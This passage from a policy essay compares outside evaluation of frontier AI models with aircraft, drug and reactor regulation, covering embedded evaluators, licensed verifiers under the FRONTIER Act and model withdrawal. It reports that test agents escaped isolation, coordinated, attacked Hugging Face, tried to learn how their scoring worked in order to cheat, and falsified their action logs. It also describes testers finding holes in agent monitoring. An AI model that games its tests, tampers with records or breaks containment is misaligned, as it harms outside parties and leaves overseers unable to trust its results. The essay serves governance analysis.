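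### The developer's own tests

Before releasing a model, a large developer normally tests it and publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. It also writes a safety framework that explains which risks it considers unacceptable and how it will test for them. State laws now require such frameworks but let the company write them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes the company's existing safety processes and also serves as the framework that California requires.

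Manufacturers' employees did about 94 per cent of aircraft certification work in 2018. The equivalent figure for AI would be close to 100 per cent, because the government's tests are voluntary. Boeing's unit judged aircraft against the FAA's rules, whereas an AI developer largely sets the standard for its own models.

### Evaluators working under contract

OpenAI has invited outside organisations to test its major models since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes some of the terms, which include non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers to pay all the testers, though some decline, and the payment never depends on the result. Testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and the contract treats even their results from an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. The company says it reviews publications for confidentiality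 and accuracy, but the contract terms it has released don't limit its reasons for refusing approval.

Within these limits, testers can see a good deal. Some GPT-5 testers received versions with fewer safeguards, and others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Reviewers can also examine a developer's argument instead of repeating its tests. To review Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, METR (2025) read an unredacted copy and an internal team's draft critique, and interviewed key employees.

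### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their offices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "employee-like access".

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for this work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued against this kind of tie in an open letter. Accenture's reviewers don't work for Anthropic, but their employer could lose other business if a review goes badly.

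METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks more independent. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

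These rights apply only to Anthropic's most trusted evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. At the lowest level, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviews one chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research placed six people in the company for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's tests of how models behave after training. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

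The assessors can see less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. They may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, although they can ask to speak to others. OpenAI also approves the individual assessors in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other critics object to much the same terms.

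OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It could use existing proposals, however. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's framework of four assurance levels for AI audits. AVERI launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI.

### The White House Accord and Illinois

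The White House Accord, which Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September, encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Accord is voluntary, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody had settled how the evaluators would be funded, what they could see or who they would report to. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of its commitment under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company can therefore claim to have met the Accord through agreements whose terms it negotiated itself.

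Illinois legislators went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo independent audits. The bill sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that it doesn't create a system for licensing auditors. The state therefore can't respond to poor audits by revoking an auditor's licence.

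### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in the summer, would fill that gap with independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would have to hire an IVO. Somewhat smaller developers would need only an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, and the auditor would not need a licence.

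An IVO would assess whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of weapon, crime or loss of control. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. The assessment would cover models that a company uses only internally, which the two Senate bills on compulsory testing leave out.

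At least every six months, the IVO would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether it was adequate. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

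Except in such an emergency, an unfavourable report would not stop a release. Developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for denying an IVO access or failing to respond to its report, but the section on IVOs doesn't expressly require them to adopt its recommendations. A developer could apparently reject the advice, explain why and go ahead with the release, although it would have to publish a redacted version of the report.

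The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it had verified failed to keep risk at an acceptable level, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not apply. This exception gives the IVO a strong reason to document the problems it finds. The department would also have to remove an IVO that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

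The threat of losing a licence matters more because the bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over the disasters they fail to prevent. But if only two or three IVOs existed, officials might hesitate to close one, because its clients would have nowhere else to go.

The bill also handles a shortage of reviewers awkwardly. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the department first licenses one with capacity to take on a client. Until then, a shortage postpones the duty without delaying any model. After that, every developer above the threshold must hire an IVO, and the section makes no exception for a company that can't find one with capacity. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether IVOs had enough capacity, which would at least give Congress some warning.

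### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported in October that Anthropic had privately offered lawmakers a bill of its own. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. As in the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

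The main difference is that the Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Anthropic has an interest in this rule because the government forced it to switch off two models in June without going to court. A hearing would guard against political abuse but could delay action in an emergency. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

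The table compares these arrangements with Boeing's ODA unit under the rules that have applied since 2020.

| | Boeing's ODA unit | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | IVOs under the FRONTIER Act | Evaluators under Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the reviewer | Boeing | Outside organisation | Licensed outside organisation | Registered outside organisation |
| Who selects | Boeing, but the FAA approves each member | Developer | Developer, from the licensed IVOs | Presumably the developer |
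| Who pays | Boeing | Anthropic pays Accenture; some nonprofits may use their own funds | Presumably the developer | Developer may pay |
| What the government keeps | Certificates and any findings it has not delegated | No formal role | Licensing, extra assessments and emergency orders | Power to ask a judge to halt a model |
| What the developer must hand over | Safety-critical software details and how systems can fail | Whatever the agreement covers | Unredacted records and access to staff and systems, as needed | Test findings |
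| How authority ends | FAA takes back tasks or lets the ODA expire | Agreement ends | Commerce Department revokes the licence | Not yet public |

On paper, IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's unit because they would not work for the developer. But the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft until its questions are answered, while neither AI bill requires a favourable report before release.

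### How the aviation failures could recur

Unlike the members of Boeing's unit who reported undue pressure, embedded evaluators don't depend on the developer for promotion. But they do need access from the developer and information from its employees. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. In a post on X that CNBC quoted, Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem.

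OpenAI's rules on conversations with its employees create a similar difficulty. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Under ODA before 2020, engineers with broader concerns similarly had to raise them inside Boeing. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. That makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a refusal than it was for Boeing's managers to ignore a concern.

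MCAS became dangerous after Boeing had finished its safety assessment. AI models also change late in development. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model received both early versions and the final candidates for release. Access to the final candidates helps only if testers have time to repeat their tests.

Reviews of risk reports are slower still. METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May, and its review of the same section of the August report in November. Anthropic may have heard the criticisms earlier, but it had already released newer models by the time the public could read the second review. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to issue a new report within seven days of concluding that an earlier finding no longer held. That would help only if the developer promptly told the IVO about relevant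 changes or gave it continuous access.

At Boeing, nobody considered the sensor, the software and the pilots together. OpenAI has divided its review among four organisations, and METR's part covers less than METR had proposed. As thezvi points out, none of them is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A weakness in training might matter only because the company's monitoring would miss it, and if separate teams studied the training and the monitoring, each could conclude that its part was acceptable. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by letting an IVO hire specialists while keeping the IVO responsible for the whole assessment.

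The FAA's Boeing office had too few engineers to supervise the company's unit. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would supervise only a few IVOs, but before licensing each one it would have to judge whether every element of its methods was adequate. Making that judgement takes staff who could do the assessment themselves. The June draft from which the bill developed would have given this work to the department's AI testing centre and let it collect fees from IVOs and developers and pay experts more than normal government salaries, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In the July bill, the developer registration fee covers only the cost of registration.

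### Cases in which outside review made a difference

The best-documented example concerns gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. To find out how dangerous the model could become if criminals trained it further, OpenAI did such training itself and asked outside experts, including METR, to review the method. OpenAI changed the final version of the experiment on their advice, recorded which recommendations it adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The review improved the evidence behind the release, but OpenAI doesn't claim that the review changed its decision to publish the model.

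Outside testers have also found faults in safeguards. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026. In October METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with someone from Redwood Research. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, testing by the American and British governments led to "concrete improvements" in the company's systems.

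No outside evaluator delayed or stopped a release in any of these cases. The clearest case of an outside finding leading to a model's withdrawal is still the Amazon researcher's discovery about Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew that model after its release, and only because the government used its legal powers. Evaluators may persuade developers to make changes that neither side publishes, so the public record probably understates their influence. Still, that record gives little reason to expect that a developer would cancel a profitable release on an evaluator's advice alone.

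### Independent firms or government reviewers

Defenders of private evaluators can reply that the comparison with Boeing is unfair. An engineer in Boeing's unit had one employer, whereas METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI and could survive the loss of either. It has also raised about $71 million in commitments, so it does not need to rely on fees from the companies it reviews. An evaluator that works with several developers can also use a weakness it finds in one company's monitoring to decide where to look in another's.

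This reply is convincing for METR but less so for evaluators with commercial ties. According to a report relayed by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire turned it down. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that depends on fees may find one client too valuable to offend. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods and mandatory disclosure of assessors' conflicts of interest among its rules. These rules reduce the problem, but a licensing body that the developers don't control would be better placed to enforce them.

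A government body would not have these conflicts, but it may know less and have less money. The FAA's own review missed the flaw in the 787's battery, and OpenAI says that few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and expertise to run experiments like those on gpt-oss. METR raised $71 million in six months, about seven times the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre, though METR may spend it over several years.

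MeriTalk reported Gottheimer's claim that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviewers. The claim about capacity is well supported. Three researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July had six days on site, or at most 18 person-days in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a similar point about METR's team at Anthropic, saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

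More staff would not help where evaluators lack access. A larger Apollo team at OpenAI still could not read Slack messages or talk freely to employees outside the approved list. Evaluators may also need clearances to judge whether a model's answers could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the relevant information may be secret, but they need no clearance to check whether a company's monitoring catches a disobedient agent. Government reviewers could therefore concentrate on weapons and repeat a sample of the private evaluators' other tests. The repeat tests would also show the Commerce Department, before an accident did, whether an IVO was missing problems.

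## Where AI differs from drugs, reactors and aircraft

Private evaluators and government officials would both have to review a product unlike any that the FDA, the NRC or the FAA approves. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, examines this difference in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). The paper defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval regulation works for drugs because the FDA can tell what the product is, who makes it and whether anyone has tested it, and has accepted ways to measure the risks. They doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet, but think it might in future.

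### Harm before release

A failed drug on a laboratory shelf endangers almost nobody, so it makes sense for the FDA's main decision to be whether a drug can be sold. But an AI model can do serious damage while it is still inside the company.

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began testing how well several of its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of the models that were each meant to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them began messaging each other. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had impossible tasks, and they were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

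OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company had called it a "pre-release" model in July. Either way, a review before release could not have prevented the attack. The agents were also taking the kind of test that a reviewer would ask for, so a law requiring more tests of dangerous abilities could cause more accidents unless it also required developers to contain the models. Even that may not be enough, because AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

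Regulators in the older fields also control some steps before sale. A drug company needs the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people, and a utility needs a licence before it loads fuel into a reactor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that NRC inspectors work inside nuclear plants and that the FDA sees trial plans before testing begins. The attack on Hugging Face is therefore a poor argument against permits in general, though it is a good reason not to copy only the last step of drug approval.

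Reviewing models only before public release could make matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, argues that the danger arises when a company lets a model automate AI research. If that model has harmful goals, it may pass them on to its successors, and by the time reviewers see a successor, it could be able to deceive or outmanoeuvre them. A long delay before release also leaves officials and outside researchers less aware of what the newest models can do. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later.

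The post acknowledges that criminals could misuse a model released early and that competitors could use it to speed up their own research. The second risk is serious for anyone who wants to slow the whole industry, because holding a model back from competitors may slow them down even if its developer carries on. A short review also adds little to the existing gap between a model becoming available internally and its announcement. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, so a 30-day review during that time need not have delayed anything.

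### A product without a fixed form

Developers and their customers can keep changing an AI model after its release, which makes it hard to say when a new review is due. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these changes also make it harder to learn from experience. The FDA can combine the records of thousands of patients who took the same drug, whereas a report of harm from one version of a model may not apply to the next.

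After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Testing the model without these would greatly overestimate the risk to ChatGPT's users, while testing only ChatGPT would underestimate the risk inside the company. Approval would therefore have to cover a model with its instructions, tools and monitoring, much as the FAA certifies an aircraft with its software.

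Models also behave differently in groups. Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved things together that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing a single agent would not have revealed this behavior, and reviewers can't test every possible combination of agents.

Changes inside a company can also be too gradual to trigger a review. Kwon and Casper describe a system that reviewers assess in January and engineers adjust every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to report. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let large developers set their own criteria for which changes they must disclose. A regulator could instead repeat a fixed set of tests every few weeks and require a full review when the results differed too much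 from those it last approved.

These differences don't rule out a permit system. Carpenter and Ezell note that the law helped give drugs a fixed identity by creating categories such as "investigational new drug". Legislators could create similar categories for AI, but each approval would cover less and expire sooner than a drug's, so reviewers would have more work per product.

### Tests that may miss the danger

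Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of good tests perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI. Drug reviewers know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent,

so the reviewers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that.

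An AI developer can run 3,000 tests just as easily, and the arithmetic is the same. But the result applies to real use only if the model meets similar situations there and behaves the same way. A patient's liver reacts to a drug the same way in or out of a trial, whereas a model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

The agents in the July attack paid close attention to how their test worked. At least 20 per cent of the agents the investigators sampled showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained successful falsifications, all of them small. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human reviewers. The attack is therefore evidence that models can corrupt test results, but not that they pretend to be safe to win approval.

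Testers can also fail to imagine what might go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell compare testers' deliberate attacks on AI models with regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studied the FDA as a model for regulating AI, adds that drug reviewers can check whether a medicine works against an agreed measure, whereas the makers of general-purpose AI rarely make claims specific enough to test.

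In a memo on the FDA model, the institute proposes using approval mainly for particular applications and borrowing from financial regulation for the general models underneath them. This could work well for a tool that reads medical scans, but it would do little about the risks that advocates of pacing worry about most, because the model that attacked Hugging Face wasn't part of any application.

Drug regulators did not start with good tests either. Under the first federal drug law, passed in 1906, the government could act against most medicines only after they were on sale. Carpenter and Ezell describe how the later approval system developed alongside pharmacology and statistics over most of a century, and how the FDA's demands led companies to do more research. They also concede that learning from experience fails if society cannot recover from the first serious accident.

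Nuclear power is a closer precedent on testing, because its reviewers had to judge accidents that had never happened. The AEC was still licensing large reactors when tests on a small model core cast doubt on their emergency cooling, and more reviewers would not have resolved that doubt without more experiments. The weakness of AI tests limits what we can learn from the precedents more than any other difference between AI and the older fields. The FDA could speed up its decisions by hiring people who already knew how to judge a trial, but if an AI regulator doubled its staff without improving its tests, it would make more decisions without making them more reliable.

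### A few large applicants

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. That is about 47 a year, and only some would have counted as frontier models. By comparison, the EPA received 617 notices a year for new chemicals before 2016.

With so few applicants, a sudden rush is more likely than a long backlog, because competitors often release models within days of one another. If four models arrive in the same week and a team can review only one at a time, the last developer will wait about four times as long as the first, even if the team had nothing to review the month before. An AI regulator would therefore need enough staff to handle a rush. Between rushes they could do other work, such as developing tests, but legislators may see their positions as an easy way to save money.

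An AI regulator would learn slowly from its own record. The FDA approved 259 drugs with new active ingredients between 1993 and 2000, too few to show whether faster reviews had made drugs less safe. If an AI regulator reviewed ten major models a year, it would need about 26 years to make as many decisions.

In other ways, a small industry is easier to regulate. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best when there are few enough companies for the regulator to know them all. A company that will soon need another approval also has a reason to deal honestly with its reviewers. This advantage could disappear if cheaper training methods let many small developers build dangerous models, or if the companies that adapt models come to matter as much as those that train them.

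Reactors and aircraft are a better guide to AI than chemicals are, because there are few applicants and each decision is very important. The FAA's worst recent failure came from misjudging one system on one aircraft model, and nobody could have predicted it from average review times.

Critics object that approval favours large companies and takes too long for AI. According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to registration, whereas AI models often come and go in 10 to 15 months. The drug figure is misleading because most of those years are spent on research and trials, not review. A ten-month review like the FDA's would still take up most or all of a model's useful life, while a 30-day review would take up 7 to 10 per cent of it. A size threshold can exempt start-ups, so both objections depend mainly on how long a review lasts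 and whom it covers.

### Withdrawing a model

Drug regulators rely heavily on approval before sale because they find it hard to correct mistakes afterwards. AI Now concluded that the FDA becomes much less able to act once a drug is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up trials they had promised.

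A developer can withdraw a model much faster if it runs only on the developer's own computers. Anthropic received the government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5.21 pm on 12 June 2026, and by 12.25 am *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that both were off. The FAA can also ground a whole fleet within hours of deciding to, but a drug recall has to reach every pharmacy and patient. The ability to withdraw a model this quickly is a good reason to accept a shorter review before its release, provided officials can suspend it afterwards.

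But fast withdrawal only helps if somebody notices the problem. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI's alarms did not prompt an investigation until 19 July. Switching a model off also can't undo an attack it has already carried out or recover a stolen copy.

Suspending a model that hundreds of millions of people use is also disruptive. Fable 5's users had to wait until 1 July to use it again, the day after the government lifted its restrictions, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The Cato Institute, which opposes FDA-style approval, argued that this informal system was in some ways worse than formal licensing because companies had no published standard to meet and nowhere to appeal.

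Nobody can recall published weights. The closest precedent is a persistent chemical, since a ban stops new production but does not remove what has already escaped into the environment. Rejecting a model does not remove the danger either. Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone could steal a rejected model and use it, whereas a drug that fails its trials is of little use to a thief. A regulator would therefore have to check how well a developer protects its weights, and require a much longer and more careful review before anyone publishes them.

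### Reliance on the developer

Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI for almost everything in their investigation. The company gave them over a thousand complete records of its agents' actions and reasoning, and generous access to AI models to analyse them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their account except the general terms of the arrangement. They wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. The Decoder reported that METR, where two of the three investigators work, wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data.

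Like AI reviewers, drug reviewers rely on the developer, which pays for the trials and writes up the results. But the FDA can demand those results because the company cannot sell the drug without the agency's approval. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator's control over testing depends on this veto. The main difference, then, is that AI reviewers lack the power to refuse approval.

A veto would not help with problems the developer's own managers don't know about. An OpenAI team noticed agents using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise the significance of that discovery. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several such warnings. An outside reviewer who had interviewed only those managers would have missed them too. Similarly,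 the FAA's test pilots knew that MCAS had changed, but its certification engineers did not. This makes the 737 MAX an especially relevant precedent for AI, and it suggests giving reviewers direct access to the developer's records.

### Countries that do not wait

When the FDA kept thalidomide off the American market, it protected most Americans even though other countries were selling the drug. Requiring an American permit for AI models would give less protection, because someone abroad could build a dangerous model and use it to attack American computers. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs. They also warn that developers might move their laboratories and data centres to countries with weaker rules.

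Drug regulation offers some grounds for optimism. Carpenter and Ezell note that European countries long had looser rules than the United States, but they moved towards American standards rather than causing the United States to lower them. Experience with AI so far is also fairly encouraging. GovAI found that companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the European Union and 7 per cent in Britain, and that these shares generally fell over time. It tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delayed or withheld releases to regulation, mostly rules on personal data. Developers usually chose to comply with the rules rather than give up the customers.

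However, the GovAI figures concern sales. A company can satisfy European rules on release while training its models elsewhere, so a large market gives a government less influence over development. AI companies, unlike drug companies, are also racing to build a product that would help them invent the next one.

International competition is a much bigger problem for pacing AI development than for making it safer. American rules could reduce accidents at American companies whatever other countries did, and the model that attacked Hugging Face was American. But if the United States slowed development on its own, foreign developers could catch up and then determine how fast AI advances. A fixed 30-day delay would shorten American companies' lead by at most a month, while a limit on the rate of development would shorten it more each year.

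### What makes AI easier to review

Testing a drug takes years because researchers have to give it to people and wait to see its effects. Reviewers of an AI model can run thousands of copies at once and repeat a test the same day if they doubt the result. The July evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents, far more subjects than most drug trials have.

Investigators can change one part of an AI system at a time to see how it affects behaviour. OpenAI isolated the effect of ChatGPT's instructions and software by running the same kind of test with and without them. METR has proposed removing parts of a model's training data to see which ones caused a behaviour, although this is expensive because it requires retraining the model. Crash investigators could not have rerun a 737 MAX's final flight hundreds of times with a different version of MCAS.

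Developers can also keep a record of everything a model does, including the reasoning it writes out. After the attack, OpenAI searched its stored records and found that some of the same misbehaviour had been growing more common during training. It concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight, but the records made this check possible. Drug regulators have nothing as complete, because doctors and patients fail to report most side effects.

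These advantages make a review of a few weeks more realistic for AI than for drugs or reactors. Skilled people still have to decide what to test and make sense of the results, and someone has to provide the computing power. Records are only as reliable as the system that keeps them, so a developer should store them where its agents cannot alter them.

### What review would have to control

To slow AI development, a review has to cover the steps that lead to the next model. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, some later changes to a model and the operation of large data centres. The table compares three points at which a regulator could require permission.

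| Step that needs permission | Closest precedent | Effect on the pace of AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Construction permit for a reactor | Can limit how many large models developers train | Dangerous models that need less computing |
| Using a new model inside the company | FDA permission to test a drug on people | Can delay the help that each model gives in building the next | Gradual changes and use that the developer conceals |
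| Releasing a model | FDA approval for sale | Mainly delays customers | Everything that happens before release |

Training is the easiest of the earlier steps to detect, because the largest runs need data centres whose owners can see how much computing a customer uses. Internal use leaves no such trace. Kwon and Casper point out that Senator Hawley's bill would require developers to hand over code and models on request, but officials can't ask a company for a model they don't know exists.

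State laws do a little more. New York's law requires large developers to register, and both New York and California require them to report quarterly on the risks of internal use. But regulators receive only summaries. Neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that triggers a risk assessment, and neither requires developers to get permission.

OpenAI's response to the July attack suggests that controls on internal work are feasible, although OpenAI set these rules itself and can change them. It paused some training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested smaller models for evidence that it could proceed safely. It also began requiring monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools during training or tests. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to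 pause the work.

A regulator could make similar monitoring a condition of internal use and send inspectors to check the records, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. Inspectors would not have to identify the exact day an experiment became everyday use, which Kwon and Casper consider one of the hardest problems for rules based on release. To limit the pace as well, the law would have to stop a developer from using its newest model for research, or starting its next large training run, until reviewers had finished with that model. Review capacity would then cap how many generations of AI a company could build in a year.
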